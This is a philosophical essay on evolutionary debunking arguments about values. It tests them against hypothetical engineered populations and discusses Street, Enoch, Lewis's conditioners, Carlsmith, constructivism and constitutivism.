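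She draws a parallel with morality, where it is also a conceptual truth that two situations can't differ morally unless they differ in some natural respect, such as what people do or feel. Debunkers therefore have trouble imagining different moral facts while holding the natural world fixed. But the moral principle is much less informative than Hume's Principle, which identifies the facts about pairing that settle whether two numbers are equal. The people of A and C could both accept the moral principle, because it doesn't identify which facts about C settle whether its contests are worthwhile.

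Clarke-Doane also doubts that Joyce's point about usefulness would be enough even if it were correct. A logical truth follows from any premises, so every explanation of how people came to believe one implies that their belief is true, even an explanation that mentions only an injection of random beliefs. That implication therefore can't show why people are reliable about logic. So even an account of evolution that assumed the truth of arithmetic might not explain why people are reliable about arithmetic.

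Debunkers often say that people would have held the same moral beliefs even if the moral truth had been different. Clarke-Doane argues that this complaint, too, applies to non-moral beliefs. If atoms arranged in the shape of a chair did not make up a chair, people would still have believed they were sitting on one, but few debunkers conclude that nobody should believe in chairs.

He then considers whether people could easily have had false values. If basic truths about value could not have been otherwise, this depends on whether people could easily have valued different things. The more firmly evolution fixed their values, the less easily those values could have been different, and so, if those values are true, the less easily people could have been wrong. A strong evolutionary influence can therefore help defend the values the debunker wanted to discredit.

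This does not clearly favour present values, even though C's engineers could easily have chosen chess instead of painful contests. Suppose the engineers had been so obsessed with contests that they would never have chosen anything else. The people of C could then hardly have valued anything different, but their engineers' obsession would not make them better judges of what a victory is worth.

### Perception

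Biologists have a plausible explanation of why the senses are fairly accurate. Animals that misjudged the position of a cliff or a predator tended to die young. But people gathered the evidence for this by looking at fossils and watching animals, so anyone who uses it to defend the senses is already relying on them.

Machuca uses the philosopher William Alston's distinction between two kinds of circularity. An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is among its premises, as in "He is honest because he is honest." It is epistemically circular if nobody could be justified in believing the premises without already being justified, at least implicitly, in accepting the conclusion. The evolutionary defence of perception is epistemically circular because someone who isn't justified in trusting her senses can't be justified in believing its premises about predators. It isn't logically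 circular, since "the senses are reliable" is not one of its premises.

Neither kind of circularity makes an argument invalid, but Machuca doubts that an epistemically circular argument could establish anything new or persuade a sceptic. Most people who trust their eyes aren't trying to persuade a sceptic, though, and they have some grounds for accepting the circularity.

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova points out that people can test their eyes against their ears, but if they set aside all their senses at once, they have nothing left to test them with. She argues that anyone who demands a reason independent of all the beliefs in question will end up rejecting perception along with values. They would also have to reject the theory of evolution, since people learned about it through their senses.

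Another is that the test could have gone badly. Suppose a woman looks out of the window each morning to see whether it is raining, and then listens for rain with her eyes shut. If her eyes and ears each gave a random answer, they would agree on any given morning half the time. The probability of agreement on ten mornings in a row would be

(1/2)^10 = 1/1024, or about 0.001.

If a person's two senses agree every time she compares them, it is hard to believe that both are giving random results. She still relies on her memory of the results, and a machine that fed the same illusion to both senses would also make them agree. But the test could have given her a reason to distrust her senses, and it didn't.

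People can also test their values against one another, but agreement between values is weaker evidence than agreement between the senses. Genes can't determine in advance whether it will rain next Tuesday, so if someone both sees and hears rain that day, the natural explanation is that both senses are responding to it. But C's engineers could install a love of contests, an admiration for courage and a contempt for comfort together, and these values would support one another even if the contests were worthless.

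Dogramaci notes that many philosophers are fairly confident that evolution explains why perception is reliable, but doubt that it could explain reliable moral belief equally well. Even if they are wrong about evolution, the agreement between eyes and ears is separate evidence that perception is reliable. A defender of symmetry can therefore accept that perception and values both have unchosen causes and still give a reason for trusting perception more. But then her objection to values is that they have not passed an equally good test, and it no longer depends on their causes being unchosen.

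### Third-factor explanations

Objectivists can try to explain why evolution would have led people to mostly true beliefs about value, as biologists do for perception. Street thinks they could do so only by claiming that selection favoured people who grasped objective truths about value, which she finds scientifically implausible. A *third-factor explanation* avoids this claim by suggesting that something else explains why people's beliefs about value match the truth. In the same way, hot weather explains why ice-cream sales and sunburn tend to rise together, although neither causes the other.

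David Enoch proposes an explanation of this kind in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). In outline, it runs as follows.

1. Selection favoured people whose value beliefs led them to do things that promoted survival.
2. Survival is at least somewhat good.
3. So selection favoured people whose beliefs led them towards something good.
4. So people's beliefs about what is good have some tendency to be true.

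The ancestors in this story only needed to approve of food, shelter and looking after children, which are good partly because they keep people alive. They didn't need to detect that survival itself is good. The third factor is survival, which evolution favoured and which, according to the second step, has value.

Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, starts from pleasure and pain instead. He argues that evolution led people to value what helped them reproduce largely by making it pleasant, and to avoid what harmed them by making it painful. An ancestor who enjoyed nourishing food pursued it more keenly than one who didn't, and left more descendants who enjoyed it too. These descendants eventually came to think such food was good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, they were right, because evolution made the food good by making it pleasant, and its pleasantness also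 led them to believe it was good.

On his view, it is an objective fact that pleasure is good, and evolution only determined what people would take pleasure in. He also considers the possibility that pleasure is not usually good, or pain not usually bad. In that case, he argues, many or most of people's value beliefs are false, and objectivists would have to accept this even if they had never heard of Darwin. So either evolution pushed people's central values towards the truth, or those values are badly wrong for a reason that is not specific to evolution.

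Some evolved values don't work through pleasure and pain. Street mentions tendencies to return favours and injuries, to admire altruism and to treat outsiders worse than one's own group. Skarsaune answers that people find these much easier to give up. Christian ethics rejects repaying injury with injury, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject discrimination against outsiders. He accepts that evolution may have misled people about these matters, and thinks that anyone who believes in objective values should expect a fair amount of error anyway.

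Street objects that a third-factor explanation begs the question, because it uses as a premise one of the value beliefs that the debunker has just questioned. Vavova quotes several philosophers who are untroubled by this. Parfit, for example, says that evolution may have caused people to believe that pain is bad, but that pain really is bad, so the belief is true. Vavova agrees with Street that it is suspicious when someone admits that a bad influence shaped his beliefs and then insists that they happen to be right. But she thinks that a general ban on relying on the beliefs being questioned would undermine perceptual beliefs too.

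### The same argument from B and C

People in C could easily copy Enoch's argument. They could say that their engineers wanted people to take part in contests and gave them beliefs that led them to do so. Since contests are at least somewhat good, they could continue, these beliefs led people towards something good and so have some tendency to be true. Present people will reject the claim that the contests are good, but the people of C find it as obvious as present people find the claim that survival is good.

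They could also avoid an outright assumption, as Skarsaune does. If the contests are worthwhile, the engineers pushed people towards the truth. If not, the people of C are badly mistaken about what matters most to them, as anyone would expect of people who devote their lives to something worthless. Both claims are plausible, but together they give nobody a reason to think that the contests are worthwhile. Someone's confidence that the engineers pushed her in the right direction should match her initial confidence that the contests are worthwhile, whether that was 90 per cent or 10 per cent.

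The people of B can use Skarsaune's own premise, which is that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it. Their engineers made them enjoy the same tasks and meals every day. If the premise is true, those days contain something good, and B's people are right to think so. Present people who use Skarsaune's explanation to defend their own values therefore have to accept a similar defense of B's. They can add that B's people are missing much that is better. The premise doesn't settle that, because it doesn't imply that only pleasure is good.

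Skarsaune's premise is less helpful to C. It implies that the contests are bad for the contestants in at least one way, because they are painful. If the engineers also made victory intensely pleasant, the premise counts in favour of the contests too, but it doesn't determine how much pain a given pleasure is worth. If the engineers installed only a conviction that the contests matter, with no pleasure in them, the premise doesn't support that conviction. The people of C would then need another premise, such as that courage under pain is good for its own sake.

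The argument doesn't work for every population. Suppose some people's designers worked for a furniture company and made them believe that owning forty chairs is the most important thing in life. These people also have ordinary views about money and see no value in the company's profits. When they learn why they want the chairs, they can't find anything that both explains their belief and, by their own standards, makes it true. This gives them a reason for doubt that the people of C lack. But a more thorough designer could easily have removed that reason by also making them care about the company's profits.

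An objectivist may reply that two arguments can have the same form although only one has true premises. A forger and an honest dealer can both say "This painting is genuine, so its certificate is accurate", and only the dealer is right. If survival is good and the contests are not, Enoch's explanation succeeds and C's copy of it fails, however sincerely C's people believe it. This reply is fair, and it explains how present people's values could be better than C's even though both populations reason the same way. But a buyer who doesn't know which painting is genuine can't find out by listening to the two sellers, and present people who are unsure whether the contests are worth the pain won't find out from Enoch's argument.

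A companions argument shows that people needn't abandon all their value judgments merely because nobody chose the causes, but it doesn't settle the disagreement between A and C either. Suppose a critic convinces everyone that people may rely on basic value judgments without first proving them reliable, just as they may rely on their eyes. The people of C could then rely on theirs too. If two thermometers in the same room show different temperatures, knowing that thermometers are generally trustworthy doesn't help anyone find out which one is faulty. The colour-blind man's sister had tests that could settle their disagreement about the socks, but a companions argument supplies no such test for A and C.

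The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that people know many objective truths about what they ought to do. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in response that knowing such truths doesn't settle what to do, so even completely refuting the sceptic might leave that question open. If Clarke-Doane is right, a generation could know that it ought to build A and still face the question of whether to build it. Many objectivists would answer that anyone who sincerely asks that question has not yet understood what "ought" means.

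## The view that only appeals to origin are ruled out

Suppose someone asks a present person why she voted against building C. She might answer "Because those people wouldn't share our values" or "Because the contests would hurt them badly." On a modest reading, the symmetry objection shows only that the first answer doesn't justify her vote, and that "Nature gave us our values, and engineers gave them theirs" doesn't either. It doesn't affect arguments about pain, friendship or monotony.

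This reading relies only on the objection's third premise, that a difference in origin gives neither set of values authority over the other. It doesn't rely on the unstated premise that nothing else could give one set authority, so it doesn't lead to skepticism or indifference.

Switching the histories of two values shows which reasons this view excludes. Suppose archaeologists discovered that a vanished civilisation had engineered humans to value friendship, while a love of painful contests had evolved naturally in some other population. Anyone who had defended friendship because it was natural would have to defend the contests instead, but someone who objected to the contests because they hurt could still object.

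Some appeals to what is "ours" are harmless. A family may keep making a grandmother's soup because it was hers, without claiming it tastes better than other soup. Someone today might likewise want her values to continue because she is attached to them. But C's people can be attached to theirs in the same way, and she would still have to explain why her attachment should decide how other people live.

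### Parfit and Kahane on evolutionary explanations

A value's origin might be evidence about whether to trust it even if the origin doesn't recommend it, but Parfit thought that evolutionary origins give very little evidence of this kind. He was discussing attitudes to time. Most people would rather have had a day of toothache last week than an hour of it tomorrow. Parfit argued that this kind of preference is irrational, and he saw an obvious evolutionary explanation for it. An animal can sometimes avoid tomorrow's injury but can do nothing about yesterday's. In a passage that Kahane quotes, Parfit calls the existence of such an explanation "neutral", meaning that it neither supports nor undermines the claim that the attitude is justified. He thought it undermined only the argument that an attitude must be justified because everybody has it.

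Kahane thinks this is too weak, because the explanation may be an undermining defeater for the belief that the attitude is justified. Suppose a man defends caring less about past pain by saying that it just seems right. If evolution would have made it seem right whether or not it is, he has lost his only support for the attitude. Parfit says the question of justification remains open, but Kahane replies that we may have nothing left to answer it with.

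Parfit and Kahane disagree less than they seem to if Parfit means only that having an evolutionary explanation is neutral. Kahane's criticism applies when the explanation excludes anything that tracks the truth. So the modest reading needs a qualification. A woman who rejects C because of the pain can ignore the bare remark that nobody chose her values, but not specific evidence that her judgments about pain are unreliable.

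### Lewis's conditioners

People who could change their own values might find it harder to keep relying on them. In *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis (1944) imagines a generation that can give all later people whatever values it likes. Teachers have always tried to shape children, but he thinks these "conditioners" would have the power to succeed and would no longer feel bound by the values they passed on. A Roman father who told his son that it was sweet and seemly to die for his country believed it himself. Lewis compares him to an old bird teaching a young one to fly, and the conditioners to a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

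Their trouble begins when they have to choose which values to produce. Lewis's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The conditioners know how to produce many different kinds of conscience.
2. They must decide which kind to produce, and whether later people should have a sense of duty at all.
3. If they consult their own sense of duty, they use one of the things they are comparing as the standard of comparison.
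4. The same is true of their idea of what is good and their concern for the species.
5. So they have no ground for choosing except the strength of their own impulses.

Lewis sums up the third step by saying, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." Impulses survive this step because people can act on them without believing them to be correct, as when a man scratches an itch. But impulses come from such things as heredity, digestion and the weather, so Lewis concludes that the conditioners, who set out to conquer nature, end up controlled by it.

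He considers the reply that people mostly want the same things, such as food, sex, art and long lives, and that the conditioners could arrange for everyone to get them. He doubts that people's wants are so similar. He also asks why, even if they were, the conditioners should work hard to give posterity what it likes. If they answer that it is their duty, they are back at the third step.

Lewis makes the same complaint about people who base their values on instinct. Instincts conflict, and using one of them to settle the conflict would favour that one, so anyone who puts the survival of the species first must have got that ranking from somewhere else. He therefore rejects "Nature gave us these" as firmly as a defender of symmetry does. But he also rejects the demand that every value be justified. He thinks anyone who keeps asking "Who said so?" will destroy all values, including those behind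 the question. This is close to the charge that the symmetry objection proves too much.

Lewis's own solution is to treat some practical principles as premises that need no proof, like the axioms of geometry. He uses the Chinese word *Tao* for the traditional morality he finds in many cultures, which he calls the only source of value judgments. People may criticise one of its rules by showing that it conflicts with a more basic one. But they may not keep the duty to posterity while discarding the duty to parents, because both come from the same tradition, so either both have authority or neither does.

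The claim that values from one source must be accepted or rejected together is itself an appeal to origin. If a woman inherits two clocks from her aunt, only one of them may keep time. Lewis could reply that she needs a third clock to find this out, and that people likewise need some traditional values to criticise others. That would support his claim that criticism must start from values people already hold, but it wouldn't show that values from one source must be accepted or rejected together.

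### Judging one's own values

Carlsmith thinks the conditioners could choose without being confused. With the power to change what they love, they could ask whether to stop loving joy and beauty and start loving rocks and suffering. They could answer no, because the change would lead them to create a world of rocks and suffering, which they don't want. Lewis would object that they were using their love of joy to decide whether to keep it. Carlsmith replies that, strictly speaking, they would be using their present love of joy to choose between two possible future loves. He thinks anyone who regards herself as part of nature has to be both the judge and part of what she judges. She would be confused only if she thought she was consulting some authority beyond herself.

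The conditioners can also give a reason that isn't about their own values. Suppose a father could take a pill that would end his love for his daughter, and he would never miss that love. He refuses because she would be lonely. His love explains why her loneliness matters to him, but he isn't arguing that he should keep the love because he has it. If his only reason were "This love is mine", he could say the same about his indifference after taking the pill. The modest reading excludes that reason but allows the one about his daughter's loneliness.

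Lewis adds that "good" and "bad" would mean nothing when applied to the conditioners, because they would decide what those words mean. Carlsmith thinks this confuses a word's present meaning with a meaning somebody might give it later. People who could make "dog" refer to cats next year can still talk sensibly about dogs today.

Jordan (2008), in *The Invention of Man*, also questions Lewis's last step. How strong an impulse feels depends on motivations a person already has, so people who follow their strongest impulse haven't stepped outside all their values. Jordan's example is a man who likes chocolate but wishes he didn't. If he could remove the desire, he would do well to consider why he has it, what part it has played in his life and how it affects other people, rather than acting on a passing mood. He can make a better decision by learning more, even though he can't examine his motives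 from outside all of them.

But Jordan admits that everything depends on the state of mind someone starts in. After removing the desire, the man might not want it back, even if removing it was a mistake. Likewise, the people of C could study themselves and the world carefully and remain devoted to their contests. They could also use Carlsmith's reply, judging by their present love of contests that a future in which they love contests is better than one in which they love quiet evenings. Carlsmith's account of how people can coherently judge their own values is enough to answer Lewis, but every population can judge its values this way.

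### Bob's freedom and undirected nature

Lewis would also object to what present people do with their judgment. He thinks a generation that fixes its successors' values without believing in objective values rules them as a tyrant. Carlsmith's distinction between creating Bob, who loves joy, and rewriting Alice, who loves paperclips, partly answers this objection, because Bob has no earlier values to override. But Lewis also suggests that people become weaker when someone else has determined in advance what they will choose.

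Carlsmith denies this. Suppose that whoever comes into existence will receive a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, and that someone creates Bob because he knows Bob will choose joy. Bob can still think for as long as he likes, and nobody threatens or punishes him for considering paperclips. Carlsmith also asks readers to imagine learning that a powerful being created them because they would pursue their current goals. They would be just as free to quit their jobs or join the circus as they were before they learned this.

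If Carlsmith is right, objecting to B because somebody planned it is no better than objecting because it isn't natural. The engineers may still have done something wrong. Carlsmith mentions that creators can misjudge the consequences, fail to give the people they create what they owe them, or instil values they themselves would reject after more thought. A dictator could fill the future with happy, loyal copies of himself without rewriting Alice. Carlsmith also concedes that it may be difficult to build an ethical theory on a distinction that treats possible people so differently from existing ones.

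The distinction is also hard to apply to someone whose values are only partly formed. A small child who is being taught to share has no settled opinion of sharing for the parent to consult. Carlsmith raises a similar worry about AI systems, because developers keep altering a system during training, when it may already have values. The case of B is simpler, because its people never had any other values.

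A generation that wants to avoid tyranny might decide to leave the future's values to nature. Carlsmith sees no reason in principle to trust undirected nature more than deliberate choice. He points out that other people may still influence those values, and they have no better claim to do so than that generation has. He adds that humans are part of nature, so their choices are natural too. This should trouble someone who reveres nature as a whole. It has less force against someone who prefers chance because then nobody is dominating anyone, and Carlsmith grants that undirected nature has this advantage. That advantage gives us reason to worry about how some people treat others, but it doesn't make the values that chance produces any better.

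### The exit through constructivism

Kahane's criticism of Parfit, like other debunking arguments about values, depends on objectivism, which Kahane calls their metaethical assumption. He notes an odd result: Bernard Williams rejected both utilitarianism and objectivism, so he had no reason to be impressed by Greene's and Singer's debunking arguments against his moral views, but if he had become an objectivist, he might have had to reconsider those views too.

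Street (2012), in *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, also avoids the debunking argument by rejecting objectivism. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains Street's constructivism. For Street, a fact gives someone a reason to act if the judgment that it does withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. Street imagines two simple organisms, one that values only its survival and one that values only its death. Neither is mistaken in what it values. But if the first comes across a plant that it doesn't know is poisonous, it has a reason not to eat the plant, while the second has a reason to eat it.

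Street needs some rules for working out what follows from a person's values, but she can't treat those rules as values that hold independently of everyone, so she says they are part of what it is to judge. Suppose Joe says he must be home by midnight and knows that only the last train will get him there, but sees no reason at all to catch it. On Street's view, he isn't really judging that he must be home, much as someone without children isn't a parent.

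People can still be wrong about their reasons if they misjudge what their own values support or get the facts wrong, like a contestant in C who fights because he thinks wounds prevent disease. A man in C who makes neither mistake has good reason to fight, and present people have good reason not to build C if their values include concern for strangers' pain. Both claims can be true because they are about different people's reasons. Street accepts that anyone who began with radically different values would have correspondingly different reasons, even if everyone else found those values monstrous or bizarre.

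Constructivism therefore removes the skeptical threat to present people's values. On this view, evolution and upbringing explain where present people begin, and there are no truths about value independent of that starting point that they could have missed. But constructivism also removes the threat for C's people, so a constructivist can no longer object that their engineers failed to track the truth about contests.

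Greif doubts that the theory can work without independent values. Suppose Joe wants to live a long time and enjoys smoking. If he starts from the first value, he should give up smoking, and if he starts from the second, he should give up trying to live longer. Street thinks he should start from the value he holds most strongly, because it is more truly his. Greif replies that a man who started from the weaker value would still be valuing, though badly, so Street's rule isn't part of what valuing is. The same difficulty arises during a contest in C, when a man's love of contests conflicts with his longing for the pain to stop. Constructivists need to say which of the two takes priority before they can say what he has reason to do.

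Greif also argues that the theory doesn't allow people to evaluate their distant past and future selves. If the same were true of distant populations, present people couldn't judge C at all. A constructivist can reply that present people would be the ones building C, so their own values determine whether they have reason to build it. Present people can decide against it without claiming that C's people are mistaken about anything.

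In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) argues that Street's own theory is as exposed to her arguments as objectivism is. He thinks objectivists can fairly easily answer the first of her two arguments, which depends on evolution. The second is about how people can justify relying on their most basic ways of thinking without already relying on them. Berker considers this one of the hardest problems in philosophy, but he thinks evolution adds little to it and rejecting objectivism doesn't solve it. A constructivist, for example, still has to trust her ability to work out what follows from her values. If Berker is right, constructivism removes the worry about missing an independent truth but not this more general worry. The general worry also applies beyond values, so it gives no special reason to stop judging futures.

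### B's reply to A

The people of B can defend themselves in all the same ways. A woman in B might look at A and see people who quarrel, lose their friends and lie awake over questions they never answer. She wouldn't wish such a life on anyone. She hasn't mentioned evolution or engineers, so the modest reading allows her objection. If someone offered to make her restless and curious, she could refuse on the grounds that she would then be unhappy with days she now enjoys. According to constructivists, her values determine her reasons just as present people's values determine theirs.

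The modest reading therefore leads to disagreement, not skepticism or indifference. The present person thinks A is better, the woman in B thinks B is better, and neither has to change her mind just because the other exists.

Lewis describes two tourists at a waterfall, one of whom called it "sublime" and the other "pretty". The poet Coleridge agreed with the first and was disgusted by the second. Lewis points out that if the tourists had only been describing their feelings, there would have been nothing to disagree about, just as "I feel quite well" doesn't contradict someone else's "I feel sick". According to objectivists, the present person and the woman in B disagree about A and B in the way Coleridge supposed, and at least one of them is wrong. A constructivist can say that each is right about her own reasons. They would still be in conflict, as a couple can be when they agree on every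 fact about a house but want to paint it different colours.

### Whether this is dogmatism

Critics may say that present people have gone back to insisting that they are right. Lewis almost invites this complaint by claiming that only a "dogmatic belief in objective value" makes it possible to rule people without tyranny, and by calling an open mind about the foundations of morality idiocy. Carlsmith replies that if there are no objective values, believing in them dogmatically won't free anybody from a tyrant.

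Someone who rejects C because of the pain need not be a dogmatist, who lets nothing count against her opinion. She would reconsider if she learned that the contests hurt no more than running a marathon, and after reading a novel written in C she might see something in victory that she had missed. Her reason also commits her to judgments about her own culture. If the pain counts against C, similar pain counts against boxing. If she excuses boxing because it belongs to her own culture, she is relying on the kind of reason that the modest reading excludes.

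Suppose she and a contestant in C are both consistent and agree about everything that happens there, including how much the contests hurt, but she thinks victory isn't worth the pain and he thinks it is. She can't give him a reason that he is bound to accept. But she would need a reason to adopt his view or to give up having a view, and the fact that nobody chose the causes of her values isn't one. It seems unfair to call her dogmatic for keeping her opinion.

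The greater worry is that she can act on it and he can't. Lewis emphasises that each generation has power over later ones, which have no say in what it does to them. A juror who can't persuade the other eleven may keep her opinion, but she may not deliver the verdict alone. Present people, however, can't wait for later generations to have their say, because if they build A, the people of C will never exist.

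## The view that some minimal standards survive

Present people can't consult the inhabitants of C before deciding whether to create them, but they might find a test that those inhabitants would have good reason to accept. A *minimal standard* is a test for judging futures that is meant to hold whatever values the judge or the inhabitants have been given.

The four main candidates for minimal standards are that people's values should be consistent and rest on true beliefs, that they should meet whatever requirements come with being an agent at all, that pain is bad for whoever feels it, and that everyone's good counts equally. Each has to escape the symmetry objection, so its authority can't come from the history of present people's values. It also has to help a generation choose between different sets of values, which it can't do if they all meet it.

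### Consistency and true belief

Almost everyone has a reason to avoid contradictions and factual mistakes. A man trying to reach Leeds and a man trying to avoid it are both worse off with the wrong timetable. A critic could therefore ask whether the people of each future would still approve of their lives if they knew the relevant facts and their values were consistent. She could ask this without sharing A's love of knowledge, because she would be judging each population by its own values.

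This standard largely escapes the symmetry objection. Nobody chose what caused us to follow the rules of reasoning, but a defender of symmetry needs those rules to state her objection. The requirement of true belief is a little less secure. A man who values peace of mind above everything may prefer not to know that his wife is unfaithful, and engineers could produce a whole population like him. If we insist that his contentment should survive learning the truth, we give truth an importance that he denies. But even he needs true beliefs about what will keep his mind at peace.

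Consistency alone excludes very little. It rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But it allows all six rankings of the three futures, and each future comes first in two of them.

Parfit imagined a man with what he called Future Tuesday Indifference, whose values seem irrational although they don't obviously contradict one another. The man cares in the ordinary way about his pleasures and pains, even on Tuesdays while he is feeling them, but not at all about what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, even though he fully understands how much the agony will hurt.

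Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. According to a reply published the same year, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, she distinguishes two versions of the case. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books an agonising operation for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to cancel it, almost as if a different person had taken over his body. In the second, he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that some odd evolutionary history gave him a weekly cycle, so that on Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, like a monk who stays calm while hot coals burn him. Imagined in this detail, Indy no longer seems so irrational, because pain hardly makes him suffer on Tuesdays.

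The reply objects that this changes the example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. He is responding to how the pain feels, not to the date. The post separates the two with a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, someone will first trick him into thinking it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original character.

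Street's defence of Indy doesn't extend to the people of C, who feel the pain of their contests as much as anyone would. But they also differ from Parfit's man, who accepts agony because of its date. They accept it for the sake of victory, as a mountaineer might accept frostbite to reach a summit. Engineers could make them more like Parfit's man by giving them the belief that an injury doesn't matter if it happens inside the arena. Many people would call that belief irrational because it draws an arbitrary line. But people with different values find different lines arbitrary, and someone in B might see no good reason to treat a friend differently from a stranger.

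The philosopher Allan Gibbard gives a more disturbing example, an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula has his facts right, and no amount of reflection would reveal a conflict among his aims. Street includes him among her "ideally coherent eccentrics", whose values are bizarre or monstrous but fit together perfectly. On her constructivist view, he has reason to torture people, although his victims have every reason to stop him. Anyone who thinks Caligula is making a mistake has to appeal to something besides consistency and true belief.

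The people of C pass this test too, as long as they know what the contests do to them. B fails only if its people's contentment depends on falsehoods, as it would if the engineers had told them that every other food is poisonous and they would want a different supper if they learned the truth. But if they could read menus from all over the world and still want the same meal every day, the standard gives no ground for criticising them.

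It may even count against A, whose people care about friendship and knowledge and so have more to be wrong about. The people of B have fewer hopes that bad news could spoil. If a woman in A discovered that her closest friend had always despised her, she would stop approving of a large part of her life.

### The requirements of agency

*Constitutivists*, as Enoch (2011) describes them in *Shmagency revisited*, hope to ground norms in the standards, motives or aims that are essential to action and agency. He credits the growing popularity of this family of views mostly to Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman. The rule against moving a rook diagonally applies to someone simply because she is playing chess. Korsgaard thinks that other rules similarly apply to people simply because they do things for reasons.

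In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she argues roughly as follows.

1. A person who notices a desire can ask whether to act on it.
2. To answer, she needs a reason, and her reasons come from how she thinks of herself, for instance as a mother or a teacher.
3. She could give up any one of these roles, but without some conception of herself she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs such a conception because she is human, and humans have to reflect before they act.
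5. So if she treats anything as a reason, she must value her own humanity.
6. People can share reasons, as they share the meanings of words, so she must value other people's humanity too.

In later work Korsgaard describes acting as *self-constitution*. A person who acts makes herself into a single agent instead of letting her strongest impulse determine what she does.

If this argument works, it applies to evolved and engineered people alike. A woman in B acts when she decides to go to lunch, and a man in C acts when he decides to enter the arena, so both are committed to whatever acting commits present people to. The argument doesn't require showing that evolution is a better source of values than engineering.

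In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), Enoch objects that a person can always ask why she should be an agent. He imagines a *shmagent*, who lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency but resembles an agent in other ways. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that she isn't really acting unless she aims to constitute herself, the shmagent can reply that she would rather do something else, whatever philosophers call it. Enoch thinks constitutivists also need to show that people have a reason to be agents, since knowing the rules of chess doesn't give anyone a reason to play. But any such reason would have to come from somewhere other than the nature of agency, so constitutivism couldn't explain where all reasons come from.

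Some constitutivists reply that agency is inescapable. A chess player can quit the game, but deciding to stop making decisions is itself a decision. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have considerably overestimated Enoch's objection because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. This seems right in general, since a man with a nut allergy has a reason to avoid nuts even though he has no reason to be allergic.

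These replies help someone who is already an agent more than someone choosing what kind of beings to create. If engineers could fill the future with either agents or contented shmagents, they couldn't escape their own agency, but they could prevent their successors from having any. Enoch's question would then be practical, even though it sounds idle when a person asks it about herself. The allergic man's reason to avoid nuts gives nobody a reason to have allergic children. A constitutivist could answer that the engineers must value humanity and should therefore want it to continue. But they might value existing agents without wanting to create more, just as a teacher can value every pupil in her class without thinking the class should be larger.

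If the argument establishes only the first five steps, it doesn't rank A, B and C. All three populations act for reasons, and each person can value her own humanity. B would fail if its engineers had removed people's ability to step back from their desires. But people who want nothing else may still be able to reflect. A contented monk may have examined his life more carefully than most people and still want every day to be the same.

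The sixth step would condemn Caligula, who doesn't value his victims' humanity. Whether it condemns C is less clear. Boxers often respect each other, and C's contestants could show the same respect by stopping as soon as an opponent surrenders. A follower of Kant might say that a man who lets others injure him for glory fails to value his own humanity. The contestant could answer that courage and self-command are what he values most in human beings, and that the contests require both. The argument from agency doesn't settle that dispute. It is stronger against C's engineers, if they created people to watch them fight. But even if the engineers acted wrongly, the contestants might still live well.

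### The badness of pain

Burning a hand is usually enough to convince someone that pain is bad, without any argument. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu tries to show that this belief can survive even if we have to give up nearly every other moral belief.

Sinhababu begins with moral disagreement. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors. The killings are a minor event in a happy ending, and nobody in the story thinks they call for revenge. He takes this as evidence that ancient Greek moral judgments differed deeply from modern ones.

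1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is wrong.
2. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions.
3. So there is a great deal of moral error.
4. Where there is a great deal of error, people should keep only the beliefs that come from a reliable process.
5. Phenomenal introspection is reliable, and through it people learn that pleasure is good and displeasure is bad.
6. No other process for forming moral beliefs is reliable.
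7. So people should keep only these beliefs and whatever follows from them.

*Phenomenal introspection* means attending to what one's experience is like. A woman looking at a lemon can notice that her experience of yellow is bright. Sinhababu thinks she can notice the goodness of pleasure in the same way. Introspection sometimes goes wrong, but he points out that even Eric Schwitzgebel, one of its best-known critics, accepts that people can tell whether they are in serious pain. If a stranger's pain is exactly the same experience as hers, it has the same intrinsic features and is just as bad, so the argument does not lead to selfishness.

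Sinhababu uses this account to answer Street and Joyce. Creatures that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed poor beliefs about their surroundings, and many would have died without reproducing. Selection therefore favoured accurate introspection. The belief that pain is bad is a by-product of an ability that evolved because it was accurate, so learning how the belief arose is no reason to abandon it.

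Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, doubts a similar appeal to introspection. A debunker can accept that a person may learn by introspection that she is in pain and what the pain is like. But if the pain's badness is an objective and necessary truth, it is hard to see how anyone could discover it that way. Kahane adds that evolution has given people a powerful tendency to believe that pain is bad whenever they feel it, but no comparable urge to believe that lemons look bright. A person who believes that her pain is bad therefore can't be confident that she is only describing her experience.

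Carlsmith makes a related criticism of the view that pleasure's value is something over and above pleasure itself. He argues that direct acquaintance with one's own experience wouldn't explain how anyone detects the extra thing. Sinhababu can answer that there is no extra thing, because he thinks goodness may simply be pleasure, as water is H₂O. On that view, whoever notices pleasure has noticed something good. But people noticed water for thousands of years without knowing it was H₂O, and Sinhababu accepts that an identity of this kind doesn't guarantee that anyone can recognise goodness by introspection.

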